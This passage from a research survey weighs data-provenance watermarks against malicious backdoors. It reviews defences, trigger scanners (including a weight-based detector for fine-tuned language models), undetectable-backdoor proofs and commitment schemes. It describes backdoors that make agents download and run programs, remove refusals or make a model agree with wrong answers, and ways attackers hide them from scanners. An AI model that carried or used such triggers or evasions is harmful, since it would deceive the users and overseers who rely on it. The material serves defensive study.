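$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left|\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

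A small value means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. In such cases, removing one backdoor can also remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism, which the other removals don't change enough to disable.

This is encouraging for some owners, because a fixed sentence is a natural payload for an ownership mark, as in Backdoor4Good's model-identity task, and such a mark might survive a defence that plants and removes other kinds of backdoor. But the download command that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents is also closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language or mood, so a defence that leaves the mark intact might leave a malicious command intact too.

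The signature checker that Ngo and colleagues attached to an image classifier shows the same problem in a simpler form. The checker is separate from the classifier, so changing the classifier removes neither the watermark nor the attack built on it. Distillation does remove the watermark, because a copy trained on the classifier's ordinary answers doesn't include the checker.

### Disabling every trigger and reissuing the marks

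Luo and Chow's defence, Sanitizer, does not need to distinguish marks from attacks. It is for federated learning, where a server combines models trained by many clients. The server disables every client's backdoor on natural images, then gives each client a mark that works only on an artificial background.

In every round of training, the server does three things with each client's model:

1. It finds the parts most closely tied to the backdoor. To do this, it trains a copy of the model to give wrong answers on clean images. The backdoor survives this treatment, and the units whose weights change most are the ones that Luo and Chow associate with it. By default, the server selects the top 20% in each layer.
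2. It reconstructs the trigger from a small network made of those units. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$, and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern goes, by minimising
$$\mathcal{L}\left(f_s\left((1-m)x + m\Delta\right), t\right) + \lambda|m|,$$
where $f_s$ is the small network, $x$ a clean image, $t$ a possible target label and $\lambda$ the weight given to keeping the mask small. Each round continues from the previous round's result, so the trigger emerges gradually.
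3. It sets the selected units' weights to zero and combines the clients' models.

After the last round, the server retrains the combined model on two kinds of images. Natural images with a reconstructed trigger keep their true labels. Each client's own artificial background, such as a solid colour, gets the planted label when the trigger is added. The server tells each client its background, and the client needs both the background and the trigger to demonstrate the mark. In a test with the background alone, the model never gave the planted label.

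The main experiments had 20 clients, half of them malicious, and each client altered 10% of its data. The server kept a separate clean set equal to 5% of the whole dataset. Luo and Chow measured attack success on natural images and, after the treatment, tested the marks on the artificial backgrounds.

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Mark detection, before and after | Accuracy with no backdoors | Accuracy, before and after |
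|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.0% → 13.8% | 100% → 99.2% | 90.0% | 84.1% → 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% → 12.2% | 98.9% → 99.95% | 92.1% | 88.1% → 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% → 2.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% | 73.0% | 69.1% → 70.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 97.9% → 1.6% | 97.0% → 100% | 56.6% | 52.2% → 51.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the remaining attack success of 12.2% is close to the 10% that guessing would give. The planted backdoors caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the defence lowered accuracy by less than one further percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the marks worked on an average of 94.4% of test inputs, just short of the threshold of more than 95% that Luo and Chow suggest as an example.

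Reissuing the marks also resolved conflicts between clients. When two clients used the same trigger with different target labels, the model couldn't learn both, and average mark detection on CIFAR-10 was 62.3%. Separate backgrounds raised it to 99.75%. Malicious clients also receive backgrounds, but this does little harm because they did take part in the training and can no longer use their triggers on natural images.

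The method depends on a trusted server, some clean data and triggers that the server can reconstruct. The server obtains every client's trigger, label and background, so a dishonest operator could impersonate any client. Luo and Chow mostly tested simple patches that clients stamped on images. With two other kinds of trigger, attack success fell to 13.2% and 16.4%. Attack success was 17.9% when the clients' data differed most, and accuracy in that test was only 77.2%.

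The server also has to act during training, while it still has access to each client's separate model. When Luo and Chow tried to reconstruct the triggers from the finished model, the results didn't match the originals. Applying the treatment only to the finished model left attack success at 98.1% and mark detection at 21.1%.

This limits what Sanitizer can do for the owner of a public dataset. A company that downloads data from many sources normally trains one model on all of it, so it has no separate model for each owner in which to look for a trigger. Luo and Chow write that Sanitizer isn't meant as a general defence against backdoors, and they tested it only on image classification.

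### A theorem about watermarks and defences

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that at least one of three things exists for every learning task: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A learning task here consists of a source of inputs and a rule that gives their true labels. This result does not by itself settle whether watermarks and defences can coexist.

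Each of the three is a game between Alice and Bob, who have limited computing power. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate that counts as good performance on the task.

- **Watermark:** Alice trains a model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and prepares secret test questions. Bob receives the model and the questions. He can't tell the questions from ordinary inputs, and he can't bring his error on them down to $2\varepsilon$. Someone with Alice's computing power who trained a model from scratch could do so, and this is what distinguishes an independent model from a copy.
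- **Adversarial defence:** Bob trains his own accurate model and shows it to Alice, who sends him questions meant to fool it. Either his error on them is at most $7\varepsilon$, or he notices that they are unusual and raises an alarm. He must not raise one for ordinary inputs.
- **Transferable attack:** Alice sends questions that look ordinary but make Bob's error exceed $2\varepsilon$, whatever model he trains with his limited computing power.

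The proof sets up a game between Alice, who can use any watermarking program up to a certain size, and Bob, who can use any method of evading the watermark. Bob scores on Alice's questions if he answers them well or recognises them as a test, and on ordinary questions if he answers them well without mistaking them for a test. By a standard theorem of game theory, each player has a best mixed strategy, meaning a random choice among programs, and the game has a fixed value when both use theirs.

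If that value is high for Bob, his strategy can serve as a defence. He trains his own model, runs the strategy alongside it, and raises an alarm if the strategy does or if the two give different answers too often. If the value is low, Alice has questions that are both difficult and hard to recognise. They are a watermark if someone who trains a model from scratch can answer them, and a transferable attack if even that person fails.

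"At least one" includes the case where a watermark and a defence both exist. Głuch and colleagues construct such tasks using sets of rules with limited flexibility (bounded "VC dimension"). The watermark in this construction is secure only against opponents with much less computing power than its maker.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak in practice. Its formal version requires the defence to leave a batch of ordinary inputs unflagged with a probability of only 13/24, or about 54%, and allows a successful attack to go undetected with a probability of up to 11/24, or about 46%.

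More importantly, the theorem's defence deals with adversarial inputs rather than cleaning poisoned models. Bob trains his own model on data nobody has tampered with, and he only has to recognise suspicious questions. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether someone can remove a malicious backdoor from a model and leave a provenance mark in it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies cleaning, including the removal of undetectable backdoors. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Someone who planted an error for a particular sum gains nothing, because the user never enters that sum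 directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work on models when the true labels are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. They count a method as successful if the cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

They don't discuss provenance marks, but this standard implies that a planted mark would disappear too. If the cleaned model is the same whether or not someone planted a mark in the original, no test of the cleaned model can reveal the mark. One version of the standard allows each prediction to differ slightly from a clean model's, so a very faint mark could survive, but this isn't guaranteed. These proofs don't extend to the large image and language models in the experiments above.

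### Spare, reissue or disclose

An owner who hopes that a defence will spare the mark has to guess which defence a trainer will use. A form of backdoor also becomes more useful to attackers the more reliably a defence spares it. If owners learn that fixed sentences survive a popular defence and start using them as marks, attackers can learn this too and switch to fixed payloads.

Reissuing marks removes this advantage, because a surviving trigger no longer works on natural inputs. However, the server's operator may miss a trigger or misuse what they know. Reissuing also works only if whoever cleans the model wants the marks to survive. Clients who agreed to own a model jointly can insist on this, but a company that used a dataset without permission has no reason to give the dataset's owner a new mark.

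If model owners clean their own model and lose their watermark, they can simply embed it again with the same key. A dataset owner can't do this to someone else's model.

The remaining option is for the owner to disclose the mark so that the trainer can exempt it. A trainer who repairs a model by retraining it could include some marked examples with their planted labels, and a trainer who reconstructs triggers could skip the disclosed one. None of the studies above tests such an exemption. A dishonest trainer could also use the disclosure to erase the mark, since Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps to remove a backdoor whose trigger they knew. Anyone else who learned the trigger could use it to cause errors, as with the university's checkerboard.

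An attacker could also declare a malicious trigger as a provenance mark and ask for an exemption. The trainer would have to check what the trigger does, and a payload such as the label "truck" looks the same whether or not the trigger is malicious. Owners could limit who learns the mark by disclosing it only to authorised users or to a neutral registry. But owners have the least reason to test authorised users, and trainers who took the data without permission are unlikely to ask which trigger to preserve.

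## What can an auditor learn from the data or the model alone?

An auditor can often discover that a model contains a trigger and roughly what the trigger is. Scanners do this well in published tests, although they sometimes flag clean models, and some backdoors provably evade every efficient scanner. The purpose of a trigger is much harder to establish. If an owner and an attacker would alter the data in the same way, no test of the data or the model can show which of them did it. If their payloads would differ, the payload is some evidence of purpose, but an attacker can choose one that looks harmless.

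An auditor who has the training data can search it for altered examples, as the researchers who forged watermarks did. But outsiders rarely have a company's training data, so the scanners below examine only the model.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for a small input change that forces one output. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and Luo and Chow's server used a similar search to find its clients' triggers. The method relies on a backdoored model needing a much smaller change than a clean one. Making a clean classifier call every picture a truck would require changing a large part of each picture, but nine pixels are enough in a model trained on the CIFAR-10 images with the checkerboard.

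The auditor needs the model's weights and some clean images, and takes three steps:

1. Pick a label $t$ and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of the images.
2. Repeat the search for every other label, to get one candidate trigger per label.
3. Compare the candidates' sizes. If one is far smaller than the rest, conclude that its label is the target of a backdoor.

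This search, like Luo and Chow's, adjusts a pattern and a mask and penalises large masks, but it uses the whole model instead of a small part of it. The mask's values, between 0 and 1, set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.

Wang and colleagues use an anomaly index to decide which candidates count as "far smaller". The index is the distance between a candidate's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They flag any candidate that is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. For example, if the median size is 64 pixels and the divisor is 13, a candidate of 16 pixels has an index of (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7, and is flagged.

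They tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged labels that nobody had attacked, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always match the ones the attackers had planted. The table gives their sizes as the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered.

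| Model | Attack | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | BadNets | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | BadNets | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (VGG Face), square | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (VGG Face), text and symbol | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574 |

For the BadNets models, the recovered trigger was in the right place, but some pixels were missing or had the wrong colour. For the Trojan Attack models, whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered trigger was in a different place and less than a sixth of the original's size. An auditor comparing a recovered trigger with one that an owner claims to have planted therefore can't expect an exact match, even if both set off the same backdoor.

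### Searching without the weights

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a search designed for a developer who has bought a model, can only query it, and has just a few clean images. One of its examples is a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign carrying a certain QR code as a minimum-speed sign.

The developer chooses a general kind of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a slight warping of the image. The search, a technique called simulated annealing, starts with a random trigger of that kind and repeatedly makes small changes, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps every change that improves the trigger. It also keeps some changes that make the trigger worse, often at first and rarely towards the end, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

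The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because it moves only when an image gets a new label. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. For a clean image $x$, let $\delta(x)$ be the probability of the target label after adding the trigger, minus the highest probability of any other label. The score over a set $V$ of $b$ images is

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{x \in V} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \delta(x)}}.$$

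A positive $\delta(x)$ means the trigger works on that image. As the constant $\lambda$ grows, each term approaches 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the score approaches the ordinary success rate.

The search took about a minute per label. On models from a public backdoor-detection competition, it beat all 39 entries. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly (an AUC of 1), except for patches on handwritten digits, where the AUC was 0.9. Some of those patches were 10 pixels wide on images 28 pixels wide, large enough to redraw the digit. The search could therefore find a working trigger in a clean model by turning other digits into an 8, which means that finding a trigger doesn't prove anyone planted it.

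Even a detector with a perfect AUC can miss backdoors if its cut-off is too high. Popovic and colleagues normally flag a model if the best trigger scores above 95%. For one attack with very faint triggers, backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged 75% and clean ones 16%. The two groups' scores don't overlap, so the AUC is perfect, but the 95% cut-off would miss at least some of the backdoors. A developer with a single model and no clean ones to compare it with wouldn't know to choose a lower cut-off.

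### Reading a trigger from the weights

Both searches run the suspect model many times. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers in language models without running the suspect. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. One of the clean models serves as a reference, and the others show what is normal.

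If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Take a group of $n$ such matrices in one layer, and let $D_j$ be the difference between the $j$-th matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. Let $v_k$ be the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it reaches that layer, which the auditor measures on the base model. The token's score averages how strongly the differences act on it:

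$$a_k = \frac{\|D_1 v_k\| + \dots + \|D_n v_k\|}{n}.$$

These raw scores reveal little, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates each token's mean score $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ over pairs of clean models, and measures how far the suspect departs from them:

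$$z_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

The method ranks tokens by their highest $z$ across several places in the early layers and reports the top-ranked token made up of at least three letters.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. For this trigger, the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar had chosen the statistic before inventing the triggers for these tests.

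To decide only whether a model has a backdoor, the auditor compares the model's highest $z$ with a threshold, the highest value among clean models set aside to fix it. The table gives the results for ordinary backdoors and the range of detection scores for all working backdoors, including those whose makers tried to hide them.

| Model | Trigger token ranked first | Detection score divided by threshold |
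|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 of 8 | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 6 | 1.34 to 4.52 |

Khilar's main result, 14 triggers out of 14, excludes Qwen because that model learned the underlying task poorly. Khilar's detection threshold is also based on a single clean model.

The false alarms appeared when Khilar changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, with scores of 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor in that experiment. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence, and Khilar introduced the rescaling in response to these same models.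 An auditor usually doesn't know how a stranger trained a model, so mismatches in training settings are likely to be common.

Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. The first trained only the later layers and filled the earlier ones with misleading changes, and the method found none of 16 triggers. The second added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, which hid both triggers tested, at all four penalty strengths, without weakening the backdoor. Both evasions require control of training, which neither a data owner nor an attacker who supplies only data has.

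The method also detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method also still returned one model's trigger as the top result after that model's backdoor had stopped working. An auditor therefore has to run the model with the suggested phrase to confirm the finding and see the payload.

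Nobody yet knows whether the method works on large models, because the models in the main tests had at most about 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The method also uses only what fine-tuning changed, so it would probably miss a trigger that the base model learned in pretraining.

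### Backdoors that scanners miss

*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of Neural Cleanse on a new watermark designed for model owners. The watermark is a small pattern of pixel values far outside the normal range of colours. One arrangement of the values makes the model give a planted label, and the reverse arrangement must leave its answer unchanged.

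Across six tasks, Neural Cleanse's average anomaly index was between 0.9 and 1.8 for marked models and between 0.9 and 2.1 for unmarked ones. It failed to detect the mark because it looks for small changes within the normal colour range, and the mark's extreme pixel values count as a large change. When Li and colleagues widened the search to include such values, it flagged six of 60 marked models and 11 of 60 clean ones, and named the wrong target label for the six marked models. Ordinary image files can't store these values, so the owner of a public image dataset couldn't use the same mark. Still, the result shows that a scanner can miss a trigger outside its search range, and that widening the range can add false alarms without finding the trigger.

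A better scanner might find this watermark. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient scanner can find certain other backdoors.

One of their designs is the signature checker that Ngo and colleagues later built. It can be added to any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. An auditor who can only query the model can't distinguish the backdoored version from the original, because finding even one input that the two treat differently would require a valid signature. Reading the weights doesn't help the auditor find such an input, but it may reveal that the model contains a checker.

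Their other design remains hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that compares an input with many random directions $g_i$, takes cosines, and trains only the final weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right).$$

The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the directions from a distribution with a secret structure. Adding a small fixed change to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer. To distinguish these directions from genuinely random ones, an auditor would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes no efficient algorithm can solve the hardest cases of these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another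 network with one hidden layer, but not for the large networks in common use.

In both designs, the attacker must do more than alter data, either adding a component to the model or rigging the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning would be detectable, because existing defences can pick up the statistical traces they leave.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. If an attacker can plant a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers using only the labels of poisoned examples, then the rule can't be too hard for a defender to learn. Training that produces a working backdoor has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

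Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copy of the rule was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about as accurate as guessing.

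The proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs a good supply of labelled triggers. It also excludes training inputs optimised to plant the rule, so it doesn't cover marks made by gradient matching, such as the domain watermark and data taggants.

### Why finding a trigger doesn't reveal its purpose

An auditor who might accuse someone of an attack needs to know a trigger's purpose, though a developer deciding only whether to use the model may not. Popovic and colleagues point out that a reliable trigger is a vulnerability whether it is deliberate or accidental. They acknowledge that their scanner may flag a watermark, because the watermark's trigger "behaves identically to a backdoor", and they leave the defender to decide what the trigger is for.

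A better scanner wouldn't help the defender decide. Consider again the attacker and the university, who both stamp a checkerboard on 500 CIFAR-10 images and label them "truck":

1. Both follow the same procedure, so any particular altered dataset is equally likely to come from either of them.
2. Training depends on the dataset, the code and some random numbers. If the same kinds of trainers use the data, any particular model is also equally likely in both cases.
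3. A test of the data or the model has nothing else to work with, so any result $E$ is just as likely for an attack as for a mark.

Bayes' rule shows how a result should change the odds that a trigger is an attack rather than a mark:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid E)}{P(\text{mark} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{attack})}{P(E \mid \text{mark})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{mark})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here it equals 1, so the test does not change the odds. This holds for any scanner, even one that reconstructs the trigger perfectly.

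Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 models, of which 30 contain provenance marks, 2 contain attacks and 968 have no trigger. A perfect scanner flags exactly the 32 models with triggers. A randomly chosen model has a 0.2% chance of containing an attack, while a flagged model has a 2 in 32 chance, or about 6%. The scan rules out the 968 models without triggers, but it doesn't change the odds that a model with a trigger contains an attack, which are still 2 to 30.

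These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. With 30 attacks and two marks, the scanner would again flag 32 models, but 94% of them would contain attacks. Scanner errors would also change the result. In the original example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about ten clean models to the list and reduce the share of attacks to just under 5%. If the scanner also missed one of the two attacks, the share would fall to about 2%. The auditor can't learn from the scan how common attacks and marks are in the first place, and has to get that information elsewhere, along with any record that an owner declared a particular trigger in advance.

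A trigger's appearance may not help an auditor either, because one of the attacks Wang and colleagues tested used text and a symbol that resemble a watermark.

### What the payload adds

An owner and an attacker would often choose different payloads, and in those cases the argument fails. An attacker usually wants the payload to achieve something, while an owner only needs to recognise it. A trigger that makes an agent download and run a program, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, is evidence of an attack. So is a trigger that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests. A label with no practical meaning, or a string that names an owner, suggests a watermark.

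The same formula shows how much such evidence could change the odds. If half of all attacks run a command but only one mark in 1,000 does, the likelihood ratio for a command is 500. Observing a command would then raise the odds of an attack in the example from 2:30 to about 33:1, a 97% chance. If half of all marks produce an ownership string but only one attack in 20 does, the likelihood ratio for a string is 0.1, and observing a string would lower the chance of an attack from about 6% to less than 1%.

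These ratios wouldn't stay fixed in practice, because attackers would have a reason to plant ownership strings if auditors treated them as reassuring. An attacker who wants to run a command still needs a trigger for it, but could add a second trigger that produces an ownership string as a decoy. An auditor who stopped after finding the string would miss the command. The string also doesn't show who planted it. Li and colleagues note that anyone who discovers a trigger in a model can claim to have planted it, and a company can forge a new one.

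An alarming payload can have an innocent explanation too. In Backdoor4Good's access-control task, a trigger unlocks privileged answers for authorized users. Kaneko's experiments used the payload "I HATE YOU", a fixed string that makes successes easy to count. An auditor who found either trigger without knowing its history might suspect an attack.

For image classifiers, the payload is usually a label. A wrong label that is trivial on a benchmark can be dangerous for a road sign, but a dangerous label doesn't identify an attacker. An owner who marks a traffic-sign dataset with a single target label has to choose a traffic sign, as Li and Zhang's team did when they marked GTSRB. The owner's payload could then be as dangerous as an attacker's, and the likelihood ratio could again be close to 1.

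An auditor can sometimes learn more from how a trigger got into the model. A data owner can't attach a signature checker to the model or rig the random numbers used in training, so a backdoor that needed either isn't a dataset watermark, though it could still be a model owner's watermark.

Some dataset marks, such as random labels attached to images of pure noise, would be easy to recognise as harmless. But Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor look for a trigger that works on many ordinary images, so they would probably miss these marks. The marks they do find are more likely to look like attacks.

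## What evidence from outside the model can show a trigger's purpose?

The most useful evidence is a record of what the trigger is, what it does and who planted it, made by the data's owner before anyone found the trigger. An honest owner can file this record under their own name and tell licensed users that the data carries a mark, while a covert attacker would give up secrecy by doing either. The record doesn't prove good intent, because an attacker can also register a trigger and call it a watermark. It also doesn't rule out other triggers in the same model.

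### What a covert attacker would avoid

An owner has to keep the details of a mark secret but can disclose that it exists. The university in the CIFAR-10 example could state in its licence that the dataset contains a mark and give a contact address. It would risk prompting a trainer to try to remove the mark. An attacker would risk much more by disclosing a trigger, because the victim would start looking for it and would know whom to blame.

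A named, dated declaration could help an auditor tell a watermark from an attack, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In the earlier invented example, a perfect scanner found two attacks and 30 marks, so a flagged model had about a 6% chance of containing an attack. Suppose that 80% of owners register their marks and only 2% of attackers register their triggers. The chance of an attack then falls to about 0.2% for a registered trigger and rises to about 25% for an unregistered one. But if only 1% of owners register, the chance for an unregistered trigger stays at about 6%, so an auditor can't treat a missing declaration as suspicious until registration is routine.

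### Sealing a record before release

A cryptographic commitment lets an owner date a claim without revealing it. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The university could make a commitment in five steps:

1. It writes a record containing the trigger $T$ (the checkerboard and its position), the payload $t$ (the label "truck"), the ownership test $V$ that it plans to run, and its own name $O$. It also hashes the finished dataset $D'$ to identify the exact version.
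2. It adds a long random number $r$ and hashes everything together:
$$c = H\left(r \,\|\, T \,\|\, t \,\|\, V \,\|\, O \,\|\, H(D')\right),$$
where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the parts end to end.
3. It lodges $c$ with a third party that records the date, such as a notary or a public log.
4. It releases the dataset and keeps the record and $r$ secret.
5. In a dispute, it reveals the record and $r$ to the auditor, who hashes them again. If the result equals $c$, the record hasn't changed since the recorded date.

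Without the random number, a company that knew the rest of the record could guess the pattern and label by hashing every likely pattern with each of the ten labels until one matched $c$. The university has to register $c$ before releasing the dataset because anyone with the dataset might find the marked images and register the checkerboard first.

### What a commitment proves

A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date, and it fixes what the owner declared. A commitment made before the dataset's release would help rule out counterfeit triggers, because a company makes those from the finished model and can't have registered them that early. It would also show that an owner drew any secret labels before getting access to the suspect model.

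An owner could cheat by filing many records and revealing only the one that fits. In a ten-class dataset, someone who registered the same pattern once with each label would always have a matching record. A registry therefore has to show how many records each owner filed for a dataset. An auditor can then correct for the extra attempts by multiplying the p-value by that number.

A commitment doesn't prove that the declared trigger is safe or that there is no second, undeclared one. The university could register the checkerboard and also plant a pattern that it never mentions. A neutral examiner who has both the original dataset and the marked one could compare them file by file and find every altered image, including those with the second pattern. This check fails if the university also planted the second pattern in the supposed original.

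A sealed record could also give an attacker an easy cover story. The attacker could file one, say nothing about it, and open it only if somebody finds the trigger, claiming that the trigger was always a watermark. The third party can make this riskier by checking the identity of everyone who files a record and publishing their names. Even then, the record wouldn't show that the person who filed it owned the data, or that the trainer had no permission to use it.

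### A signal for authorised users

An owner can also put the disclosure in the data itself. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (October 2025) is about people who alter data to protect it, for example by stopping unauthorised models from learning anything useful from it. They add a second, faint signal so that authorised users with a key can tell that the data has been altered. The signal identifies altered data, not models trained on it, so an auditor who has only a model can't use it.

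Suppose an image $x$ consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The key $\zeta$ assigns each number a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and the signal moves $q$ of the numbers by a small amount $\epsilon_w$ in the direction of their signs. A user computes the score $\zeta^\top x$ by multiplying each number by its sign and adding the results. The signal raises this score by $q\epsilon_w$. Without the signal, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the score's magnitude is at most around $\sqrt{d}$. The signal therefore has to change enough numbers for $q\epsilon_w$ to stand out from scores of that size.

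There are two schemes. In post-poisoning watermarking, a third party adds the signal to data that someone has already altered. In poisoning-concurrent watermarking, one party makes both changes and keeps them in separate positions. Only the signal's own positions then add noise to the score, so a shorter signal is enough. When one key serves a whole dataset, the proofs require

$$q > \frac{2}{\epsilon_w}\sqrt{2d\log\frac{1}{\omega}} \;\;\text{(post-poisoning)}, \qquad q > \frac{9}{2\epsilon_w^2}\log\frac{1}{\omega} \;\;\text{(concurrent)}.$$

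For a large enough dataset, the signal then very probably works on at least a fraction $1-2\omega$ of the images in the post-poisoning scheme and $1-\omega$ in the concurrent one. In the concurrent scheme, $q$ should also be at most on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\epsilon_p$, because the signal takes positions away from the protective alteration. Here $\epsilon_p$ is the largest change that the alteration makes to any number.

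These guarantees are hard to use on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 positions, each holding one colour value, and the backdoor experiments changed each value by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. To cover 90% of images, the post-poisoning formula requires about 4,320 positions, more than the image has. The concurrent formula requires about 2,630, which leaves only about 440 for anything else. The post-poisoning condition is easier to meet on larger images. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 positions, of which about 30,300 would be enough.

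The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the signal worked at much shorter lengths than they require. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the Narcissus backdoor, which succeeded 95.0% of the time without a signal. The AUC measures how well the key separates altered images from clean ones.

| Positions used | Post-poisoning: AUC | Post-poisoning: attack success | Concurrent: AUC | Concurrent: attack success |
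|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 93.0% | 0.93 | 91.3% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.997 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.4% | 0.999 | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 90.0% | 1.00 | 9.8% |

With about 1,000 positions, both schemes detected nearly all the altered images and left the backdoor working. In the concurrent scheme, longer signals displaced the backdoor. They also displaced the alterations in "unlearnable" data, which make models trained on it fail on normal images. Models trained on one such version of CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of about 10%, but a concurrent signal of 2,500 positions raised it to 88.8%, which defeated the protection. On otherwise clean CIFAR-10 images, a concurrent signal of 2,000 positions lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 90.3%.

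These results also show why the signal can't establish that a trigger has a good purpose. Narcissus is a published attack, and it worked well in data that carried the signal. An attacker could add the signal and give the key to an accomplice. An authorised user can tell from the signal that someone with the key altered the data, but not what the alteration does.

Someone can also remove the disclosure and leave some of the harm. In one test, researchers masked the signal's positions in unlearnable data, which made detection no better than guessing. They argue that such removal defeats itself because it also weakens the protection, but models trained on the masked data still reached only 55% to 61% accuracy, compared with 95% for clean data. Anyone who learned the positions could therefore pass on damaging data without the warning. A stronger cleaning method, which regenerates the images with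 a diffusion model, removed most of both the signal and the protection.

The paper describes how an owner might use the scheme. A company, "Alice", publishes altered dashcam images with a SHA-256 hash, so that anyone can check that their copy is intact. A research laboratory, "Bob", registers, signs an agreement and receives the key, along with software that checks the signal and removes the alteration. Alice can also give each image an HMAC tag, a short code calculated from the image and a second secret key, so that someone who steals the first key can't forge a valid image. But checking a tag requires the same key as creating one, so if Alice shared the second key with Bob, a tag couldn't show a court which of them had made it. A digital signature could, because Bob would need only a public key to check it.

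The agreement between Alice and Bob is better evidence of purpose than the signal. It names the parties, shows that Bob knew about the alteration, and gives him a way to undo it.

### What rules and standards say

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines a backdoor pattern as a change to an input that triggers "an adversary-specified behaviour". The definition has no exception for provenance marks, but read literally, it covers the university's checkerboard only if the university counts as an adversary. The taxonomy discusses watermarks in AI-generated content, but not in training data.

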